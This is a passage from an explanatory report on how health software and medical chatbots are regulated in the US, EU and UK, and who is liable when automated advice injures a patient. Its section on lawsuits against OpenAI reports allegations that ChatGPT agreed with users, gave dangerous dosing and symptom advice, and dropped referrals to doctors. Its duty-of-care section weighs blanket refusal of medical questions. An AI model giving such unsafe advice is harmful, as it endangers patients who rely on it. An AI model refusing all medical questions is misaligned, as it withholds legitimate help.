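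The guidance also limits what the app can tell its user. The app may suggest to Carol that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name hypertension, call her reading abnormal, apply a clinical threshold or keep alerting her in order to manage a disease.

Apple needed clearance for its hypertension alert, which names the condition but never shows a blood pressure reading. A wellness tracker can show a reading of 148/92 without clearance as long as it doesn't explain what the number means. A user can look that up in a few seconds, so the rule limits what the app can claim more than it limits what users learn.

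One of the FDA's examples is a wearable that estimates glucose through tiny needles to show how food affects the body. Its maker tells people with diabetes not to use it. The FDA accepts that the product has a wellness purpose but excludes it from its wellness policy because the needles pierce the skin.

The FDA's test of low risk is mostly about hardware. A product fails if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses a technology such as lasers that could be unsafe without specific controls, so an app that gives bad advice can pass. The policy covers a calorie tracker whose maker claims that a balanced diet "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes. Suppose Carol follows such an app, halves the 60 g of carbohydrate in her lunch and forgets to reduce her insulin. She injects 3 units too many, which on her settings is enough to lower her glucose by 150 mg/dL, more than her target level of 120.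 The FDA notes that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### The four criteria for decision-support software

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from sensors.
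2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as details from a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It allows the professional to check the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses the stream of readings from Carol's glucose sensor is a medical device, even if only her doctor sees the output, because the stream is a pattern. A single glucose result from a laboratory, by contrast, counts as medical information.

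FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria, with dozens of examples.

| What the software does | Who gets the output | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs, based on the patient's record | Clinician | Not a device if the clinician can check the basis |
| Predicts the risk of future heart disease or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Clinician | Does not enforce the device rules |
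| Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Clinician | Regulates it as a device |
| Checks sensor readings every 30 minutes for possible low glucose | Clinician | Regulates it as a device |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose | Patient | Regulates it as a device |

The 24-hour prediction does not qualify for lenient treatment because it is urgent. The FDA considers a clinician who has to act quickly unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its prediction.

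The exemption relies on the professional to do some of the checking that a regulator would otherwise do. A doctor who reads "consider a statin" can open the guideline, notice that the software left out a kidney problem and reject the advice. Carol usually can't do this, and the FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The insulin calculator doesn't qualify for the exemption for two reasons: its user is not a professional, and the decision is urgent.

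### A calculator that names a drug

Suppose Carol's doctor uses a program that calculates her 12% heart risk and recommends one particular statin. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that recommended a single treatment was a device, so a maker who wanted the exemption had to list alternatives even when only one option made sense. Under the new guidance, also issued on 6 January, such software is still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

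The law firm Covington points out that the guidance doesn't explain how a maker should judge whether only one option is appropriate. Several statins are often reasonable for the same patient, so a program that names just one might not qualify. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, goes too far when it describes software with a single recommendation as potentially outside the definition of a device. The guidance covers such software only through an enforcement policy, which the FDA can change without asking Congress.

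Cooley also reports that the FDA's concern about automation bias is controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the agency cites only one paper on the subject, from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the much newer trials with deliberately wrong ChatGPT advice and wrong mammogram suggestions support the FDA's concern.

If the maker puts the same program on Carol's phone, it becomes patient software and loses the exemption. The FDA might still choose not to regulate it under older policies for low-risk apps. Covington lists symptom checkers among the apps that can benefit from these policies, but the boundary between symptom checkers and regulated advice for patients is unclear.

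### What the January guidances left out

Before 2022, drafts of the decision-support guidance proposed enforcement discretion for some patient software. The FDA dropped that proposal in the 2022 version and did not restore it in 2026. Apart from the statement that patient software can be a device, the new guidance contains no new policy on symptom checkers, health chatbots or other consumer tools.

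Covington notes that it doesn't address AI directly either, although the FDA had presented it as an AI policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* finds the same gap in the wellness guidance. The two FDA documents therefore gave makers of patient chatbots little guidance on what evidence they would need.

On 7 January, the day after issuing both guidances, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The withdrawn guidance described how a maker could show that its software's output is linked to a real medical condition, and that the software calculates the output correctly and works in the intended patients.

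The withdrawal did not change the law, and makers must still show that a regulated device is safe and effective, but they have lost a common description of how to do it. The FDA seems not to have removed every reference to the withdrawn document. The decision-support guidance, which it reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, still listed the document among the FDA's existing policies and linked to the copy kept by the international group of regulators that wrote it.

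### A general chatbot asked about chest pain

The FDA could treat an app sold for assessing chest pain at home as a medical device, because it would give patients urgent advice about a possible heart attack. A general chatbot might give a user with chest pain the same advice, such as to rest, but its maker offers it for answering questions of every kind. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive in September 2026.

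The FDA's position is also partly practical. In January, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told Fox News that for products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive (2026)). He said the agency would guard against major safety concerns but not shut down a product over one inaccurate result. By August the FDA had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, so Makary's remarks may not reflect the views of its current leadership.

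ChatGPT Health is harder to classify because OpenAI built it for health questions. OpenAI said at launch that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But a product that advises someone with asthma to see a doctor within two days is close to the symptom checkers and patient advice that the FDA's policies already cover.

Dexcom needed FDA clearance for Smart Basal, which recommends insulin doses, but said that a generative AI feature it added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 did not require an FDA submission. That feature analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations.

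A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Yet UpDoc, the insulin adviser cleared in December 2025, uses a large language model to communicate with patients. The FDA probably regards the fixed dosing algorithm as the device and the language model as a way of communicating with it. If so, a company can offer patients a product that includes a language model without the FDA counting it as generative AI.

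The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI leaves these questions open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a grid that rates software by how strongly it directs the user or acts by itself, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Advice to rest with chest pain would rate high on consequences. But the grid applies only to devices, and the FDA doesn't explain which chatbots are devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also doesn't settle whether the agency would need new legal powers for the approaches it discusses.

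The paper proposes a way to test software that can be asked too many different questions to check one by one. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, calls this a competency-based approach, and MedTech Dive compares it to the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors face. The maker would have to test the finished product as well as the language model inside it.

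A federal pilot called TEMPO lets some companies collect data on patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. Unlike a general chatbot, Limbic's product has a declared medical purpose, and the pilot lets the FDA see how it performs.

Utah can waive its own licensing rules for its prescription pilots, but not federal device law. Covington lists AI-generated renewals among the products that the January guidance doesn't address. Doctronic might argue that its software meets the criterion on health professionals as long as a doctor approves every renewal. That argument would be much weaker in the later stages, when the software sends prescriptions without prior approval, so the same software could become a device once doctors stop checking each renewal first.

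### European rules

In the European Union, whether software is a medical device also depends on the maker's stated purpose. The Medical Device Regulation excludes software for general purposes or for lifestyle and well-being, so a general chatbot and a plain exercise tracker would probably not be regulated as medical devices there either.

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that advises professionals. In *Snitem v Philips France* (2017), a case about prescribing software for doctors, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. A program that recommends a statin to a doctor for a particular patient would therefore probably be a device in France, even if the FDA did not regulate it as one.

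Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in risk class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to examine the product or the maker's quality system before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess devices. Carol's statin calculator would be in class IIa at least. Her mealtime insulin calculator could be in class IIb or III, because a dose of 61 units could kill her.

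The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that must be assessed by a notified body. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. The act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

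In December 2025 the Commission also proposed reforming the device rules. The proposal would move some software into lower risk classes and stop the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law. If an app dropped to class I, its maker could generally release it to patients after declaring that it met the rules.

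In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow older European directives, under which many health apps are in class I. The maker of a class I app registers it with the MHRA and declares that it complies, without an outside assessment. The same heart calculator may therefore need assessment by a notified body in Ireland or Northern Ireland, where the current EU rules apply, but not in Great Britain.

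The MHRA plans to put more software in higher classes. It also applies the idea of intended purpose to chatbots, and said in a 2023 blog post that a language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably is. In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules, with recommendations due in 2026. Under the current system, an app can be a regulated device and still reach patients without any independent check.

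### The argument over lighter rules

Business groups and the FDA's leadership in early 2026 have made the main case for lighter rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and language model developers, which would benefit from lighter rules. Its letter still supports the FDA's two-way grid and calls for attention to patient safety and clinician oversight.

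Rules can also make products worse. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and other critics feared that makers would limit their software's features to avoid uncertain and costly regulation, National Law Review reports. For example, the wellness tracker is allowed to show Carol a reading of 148/92 but not to tell her that it is high. People without a doctor have the most to lose from such limits.

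Researchers and patient groups want the FDA to do more. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2025, experts also asked the agency to distinguish products that people buy directly from those used under a clinician's supervision, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI considerations*.

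Their case is strong because companies now face less scrutiny if they make vague claims about their products. A company that promotes an app for detecting heart attacks has to prove that the app works, but a company that promotes a general assistant does not, even if far more people ask it about chest pain. People with no clinician to correct a bad answer can end up using the software that regulators have examined least. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while companies wait for clearer rules.

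Requiring full clearance for every chatbot would not solve the problem, though. Clearance often rests on a comparison with an older product, as it did for UpDoc, and is weak evidence that patients benefit. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three of the devices on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. A general chatbot can also answer an unlimited range of questions, and a maker who feared regulation might block all medical ones, including those where the answer would tell someone to go to hospital.

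A more practical rule would depend on how people use a product as well as on what its maker claims. Once many people used a chatbot for health questions, the rule could require its maker to publish the chatbot's results on a standard set of emergencies, repeat the test after every update and report serious injuries. This would miss some harmful advice, but it would cover Carol's two o'clock question, which the present rules mostly don't.

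The comments on the FDA's discussion paper gave the agency conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight that increases with risk. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider organisations want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Even if the FDA agreed, the change would apply only to products that count as devices, so the maker of Carol's general chatbot would have no new duty.

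## Who answers when automated advice causes harm

Device law sets out what a maker must do to sell an app and keep it on sale, but it does not compensate patients whom the app injures. Carol would have to go to court for compensation, and her chances would depend partly on who, if anyone, reviewed the app's advice before it reached her.

Suppose a mealtime app recommends that a woman with diabetes inject 8.5 units of insulin before lunch when she needs 7. She logged an earlier injection correctly, but a fault in the app left out the 1.5 units still active from it. Her glucose falls to about 50 mg/dL, and she faints and breaks her hip.

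### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility concerns only what produced the injury. The fault in the app and Carol's own injection together caused it, but nobody can punish software or make it pay compensation.

A professional duty is an obligation that comes with a person's licence. A doctor who approves a dose of 8.5 units without reading the log has breached that duty, even if Carol skips lunch and never injects. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company can be liable without having been careless.

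Explaining what went wrong is a separate duty. In England, health providers registered with the Care Quality Commission have a duty of candour, which requires them to tell the patient what happened and apologise after a serious incident. An app company that isn't a registered provider doesn't owe Carol that explanation. If it settles her claim confidentially, she may get the money without ever learning why the dose was wrong.

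### The main legal routes

| Route | Who acts against whom | What they have to show | What Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's negligence | Carol sues the doctor, often with the employer | The doctor owed her care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor, and so injured her | Compensation |
| Product liability | Carol sues the maker | A defect in the product or its warnings injured her | Compensation |
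| Consumer-protection law | Usually a state attorney general, against the company | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Sometimes a refund, otherwise safer products in future |
| Licensing board | The board, against a licensed clinician | Unprofessional conduct | Nothing directly |

Under strict product liability in American law, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Carol could also sue a company for ordinary negligence, and most plaintiffs plead both. A licensing board can suspend a doctor but not an app, because apps aren't licensed, although states can prosecute people who practise medicine without a licence.

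### One wrong dose, four arrangements

If a physician approved the 8.5 units before Carol saw them, she can sue both the physician and the maker. Approving treatment for a named patient probably creates a doctor-patient relationship, so the physician owed her care. She will find it hard to show that a competent doctor would have noticed the error, because 8.5 units is an ordinary lunch dose for her. If the earlier injection was on the reviewer's screen, an expert witness could say that any careful doctor would have subtracted it. If the screen left it out, the physician has a good defence but the maker has a weak one. The board could discipline the physician if the screen showed the injection, but probably would not if it didn't.

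If a physician checked the app's first 250 doses before the company released it, and no clinician saw Carol's dose, a court might find that the physician owed her no duty, having never treated her. Even if the court found a duty, Carol would have to prove that a careful review would have exposed the fault. If the fault affects 1 dose in 500, there is a 61% chance that none of the 250 contained it, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have approved the batch. She has a better claim against the company for deciding that 250 doses were enough. Utah requires every prescription in its pilots to carry a licensed physician's name. This would give a patient there someone to name in a claim, but it does not give the physician a chance to stop the error.

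If a company runs the app with no physician, the company is the obvious defendant, and Carol's evidence is unusually good. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same inputs, so her expert can reproduce the fault by entering the same lunch. If the company's hazard log lists ignored insulin as a hazard with no control, the company knew about the problem. If it doesn't, her lawyer can point out that the 2015 audit of insulin calculators had already described it.

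FDA clearance would probably not block Carol's claim. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that clearance by comparison with an older product generally leaves state injury claims standing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full premarket approval, a far more demanding review, blocks most of them. Insulin advisers such as Smart Basal and UpDoc went through clearance. The company could still argue that Carol should have spotted the error, and in most states a jury that agreed could reduce her award.

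A general chatbot involves no doctor and no board, and the case is much harder. Carol typed in her lunch, her glucose and the earlier injection, and the chatbot replied "8.5 units". It might well reply "7" if asked again, so repeating the question proves little. She would first have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product or that its maker owed her a duty of care. One wrong answer among millions does not make the design defective, so she would also have to show that a safer design existed, such as one that passes the arithmetic to a fixed calculator or declines to give doses. The company would say that it never offered an insulin calculator. She does have a transcript, though, which most patients lack after talking to a doctor.

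### The complaints against OpenAI

Several people have sued over medical advice from ChatGPT, and the courts have not yet decided whether their claims are true. The fullest account is in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in July on behalf of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida.

According to the complaint, Winters had bowel and prostate problems that doctors took two years to diagnose. In 2024 he started asking ChatGPT-4o about his health. An early reply about a numb thigh told him to consult a healthcare provider, but such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer. The complaint alleges that the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. When he reported dizzy spells, it allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and not to treat the spells as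 serious until he had at least eight to ten more.

On 13 July 2025 he nearly died when blood clots blocked arteries in both lungs. Hours earlier he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous". According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

His lawyers make eight claims. Four allege defective design or inadequate warnings, with each fault pleaded as both strict liability and negligence. The other four allege unlicensed practice of medicine, unfair competition, invasion of privacy, and a failure of care by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who they say took personal charge of safety testing and cut it short.

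OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The suit asks the court to halt OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. The company launched Health in ChatGPT the day after the suit, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

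The claim of unlicensed practice could shift the burden of proof to the defendant. In California, a defendant who breaks a safety law can be presumed negligent if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury and breaking it caused the injury. The defendant then has to prove that it took due care. One of the two laws in the complaint forbids any person to practise medicine without a certificate. A judge would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software writes advice.

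The other law, which bars AI makers from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, looks like a poor fit. It took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after Winters collapsed, and courts don't usually apply a new law to earlier conduct. The complaint also asks for "survival damages", which in California normally go to the estate of someone who has died. Winters is alive, so the lawyers may have carried the wording over from one of their wrongful-death cases.

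The Wan case is closer to Carol's, because it concerns a dose. Bowen Wan, a Chinese national with epilepsy, died earlier in 2026, and her parents sued in California in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug. She allegedly went from 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to none. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested whether the taper contributed to her death.

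In May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said that Nelson had used a version it has since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*.

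Withdrawing a version of a model protects later users, but it is no defence for any harm the old version caused, and it can make a claim harder to prove. Nelson's family will need the company's internal records to find out how the old model behaved with other users.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

American product liability law developed around physical things, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools.

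Carol's insulin calculator looks much more like a chart than a book. A general chatbot is harder to classify because it produces text, as a publisher does, but for one reader, and it may take that reader's blood tests into account.

The Winters complaint tries to avoid the problem by challenging the design instead of the ideas. The defects it alleges include a human-like manner, a tendency to agree with the user, a memory that keeps personal details between chats, and the lack of an automatic stop in a medical crisis. OpenAI allegedly had such a stop for requests that infringed copyright.

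The mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself took a similar approach when she sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. In 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can go forward.

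A court order in February on a petition to coordinate several California suits gave them a joint title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title does not settle who is liable, but coordination would let one judge decide that for many plaintiffs at once.

### Whether the maker owes a duty of care

To claim negligence, plaintiffs don't have to show that the software is a product, but they do have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. California's general rule is that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others, and its courts make exceptions after weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. Harm from health advice was foreseeable. The Winters complaint cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

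The burden is the defence's better argument. If a company is held responsible for every medical reply as a doctor would be, though it can't examine anyone, its cheapest course is to refuse all medical questions. The complaint asks for something close to that, "hard-coded refusals" of questions about diagnosis and treatment. Such refusals might have kept Winters out of the recliner, but they could also have left Carol without advice at two in the morning, and this kind of caution failed the patient in *IatroBench* who had ten days of alprazolam left. A narrower duty seems easier to defend, such as one to test for missed emergencies, fix what the tests find and tell users about known weaknesses.

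Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI in Health Care*, advises health businesses to treat the Winters suit as an early warning and review their disclosures and escalation procedures before such claims become settled law.

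### Proving that the advice caused the harm

Winters has to show that the replies persuaded him to stay in the recliner, that sitting there caused the clots, and that other advice would have prevented them or got him to hospital sooner. OpenAI could argue that his dizziness would have kept him in a chair anyway. The complaint says that relatives urged him to get medical care, which his lawyers present as evidence of how much he depended on the chatbot. The defence can argue that he had better advice and chose not to take it.

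Missed emergencies raise a harder problem, which comes from the arithmetic of proof. In a civil case the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that of 100 people like Carol who have a heart attack, 6 die if they call an ambulance at once and 10 die if a chatbot tells them to rest until morning. The bad advice kills 4 people in every 100. But for any one of the 10 families, the chance that the delay made the difference is

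(risk with the delay − risk without it) ÷ risk with the delay = (10% − 6%) ÷ 10% = 40%

That is below 50%, so all 10 families would lose if they had only these statistics. For them to win, the delay would have to more than double the risk of death. Some American states avoid this result by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival. The English courts refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor's mistake had delayed a cancer diagnosis.

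Carol's broken hip is a much easier case, because the extra 1.5 units would lower her glucose by 75 mg/dL and her sensor would record the drop. The case of Wan's parents is somewhere in between. A taper schedule leaves a number on the record, and stopping an anti-seizure drug is known to be dangerous, but people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their tablets as prescribed.

### The states' suits

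A state that sues under consumer-protection law can avoid much of this difficulty, because it has to prove that the company misled the public rather than that a particular reply injured someone. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong, and quotes CEO Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The suit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

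OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" and that the company was continually strengthening its safeguards (The Journal, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Describing chatbots as general-purpose helps keep them outside medical device law. If a court found that OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT for managing people's healthcare, the finding could also weaken the company's position with the FDA, because advertising is evidence of intended use.

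Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits are mainly about children, violence and self-harm, but they also allege dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In its petition, Iowa accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has built age-specific protections that many rivals lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company.

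Opsahl reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, attacked Altman's remark that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do for them. The remark is less shocking than she made it sound, since using any drug or triage threshold also means accepting some harm in return for a benefit. But patients accept a drug's risks after someone has measured them and printed them on a leaflet. A company that wants patients to accept its chatbot's risks should publish how often the chatbot misses an emergency.

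### Disclaimers, arbitration and insurance

ChatGPT displayed a short notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. The Winters complaint calls this notice "small" and "meager". In its American terms of use, OpenAI has also told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, and required arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days.

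A cap on liability gives a company weak protection when a user is seriously injured. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had signed away the right to sue for negligence, because people who need care can't bargain over the terms. A chatbot company would argue that nobody needs its product the way a patient needs a hospital, but that is less convincing for users who can't get an appointment. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars traders from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

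A warning is more useful to the company than a cap because it supports the argument that Carol knew the risk and may answer the claim that nobody warned her. But users soon stop noticing a warning that appears under every reply, whether about poetry or insulin. If the reply gives an exact dose, the design encourages users to rely on it despite the warning.

American courts usually enforce arbitration clauses. Carol would argue her case in private before an arbitrator, without a jury, and the result would set no precedent for later patients. Winters has asked for a jury, so OpenAI may well try to move his case to arbitration. The clause is less useful against parents such as Wan's, because Californian courts often don't hold relatives suing over a death to an agreement they never signed. It doesn't bind the attorneys general either.

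Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah, had obtained malpractice cover for its AI system. The cover helps patients who win a claim, because a young company may not have the money for a large award, but it doesn't make the claim easier to win. Malpractice law compares a doctor with a competent doctor, and a court would have to decide whether to compare Doctronic's software with a doctor who has the patient's full record, a busy doctor approving a queue of renewals, or other software. A patient in Utah would also struggle to argue unlicensed practice, because the state has agreed to the activity.

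### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles some questions that American courts are still debating. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a remote server. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Makers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and no contract can exclude that liability. Harm includes medically recognised damage to mental health. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

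The directive also deals with the patient's lack of evidence. Suppose Carol lives in Ireland and uses a new version of the insulin app. She shows the court her log, the dose the app displayed and the hospital's notes. If these make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and hazard log, within limits that protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that the app was defective in any of three situations:

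- the maker fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered
- Carol shows that the app broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal or foreseeable use

If an injured user proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Severe low glucose after an excessive insulin dose should qualify. If the case is too technically complex for her to prove even after evidence is disclosed, the court presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

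These rules bring European patients closer to American ones in one respect, since American plaintiffs can already demand a defendant's internal documents before trial. The presumptions go further, and would help most with chatbots, because examining the inside of the model reveals so little.

It is less certain that the directive covers a chatbot's advice. Its preamble says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. A chatbot company could compare its replies to that column. The counterargument is that the chatbot generates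 advice from the patient's own details, so a bad reply is a software malfunction. An insulin calculator should be covered on either view.

The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a claim against the doctor who approved the dose still falls under national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive on AI liability for fault-based claims, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a clinic for relying on bad software therefore gets none of the new help with proving the claim.

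### Should the reviewing physician carry the liability?

The case for holding the physician responsible is simple, because the physician has a licence, insurance and the power to refuse, and the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing boards, took roughly this position in 2024 guidance that makes physicians responsible for their use of AI. Responsibility also seems to make people check, as it did in the trial of drafted reports for chronic illness.

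The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, however, has described a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human can take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and its maker. A doctor who has three minutes for each chat, whose screen omits the earlier injection and who has seen a long run of correct doses is in much the same position, and automation bias makes a missed error even more likely.

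Negligence law already partly addresses this. The test is whether a competent doctor would have caught the error, so a physician who had no real chance to catch it should win. But the physician may still spend years defending the case, and a jury that knows Carol broke her hip may think the error was more obvious than it was at the time.

The better reason for not putting all the liability on the physician is that it weakens the company's incentive to buy enough review. In the earlier example of 1,000 chats, 50 hours of reading catches 16 of the 20 unsafe replies and 25 hours catches only 8. If a reviewer costs $150 an hour, the shorter review saves the company $3,750 but lets 8 more unsafe replies reach patients. That saving is about $470 per additional unsafe reply, far less than a broken hip costs. A company that pays for the injuries will buy the longer review, but if the doctors pay,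 the company keeps the savings and the doctors can't buy the extra hours.

Each party should therefore be liable for what it controls. The physician would answer for errors that were visible on the screen and that they had time to read, and the company for the number of review hours, the design of the screen and faults in the software. Physicians could achieve some of this now by refusing to review unless the company agrees by contract to cover claims arising from its own choices, though individual doctors on hourly rates may not have the bargaining power to insist on it.

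Nobody knows how a jury would treat such a case, but two experiments with members of the public give some idea. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either followed the recommendation or didn't, and the patient was injured. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for giving standard care, and also for following the AI's recommendation.

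Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed story, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. The share fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants were also told how often the software's alarms were false.

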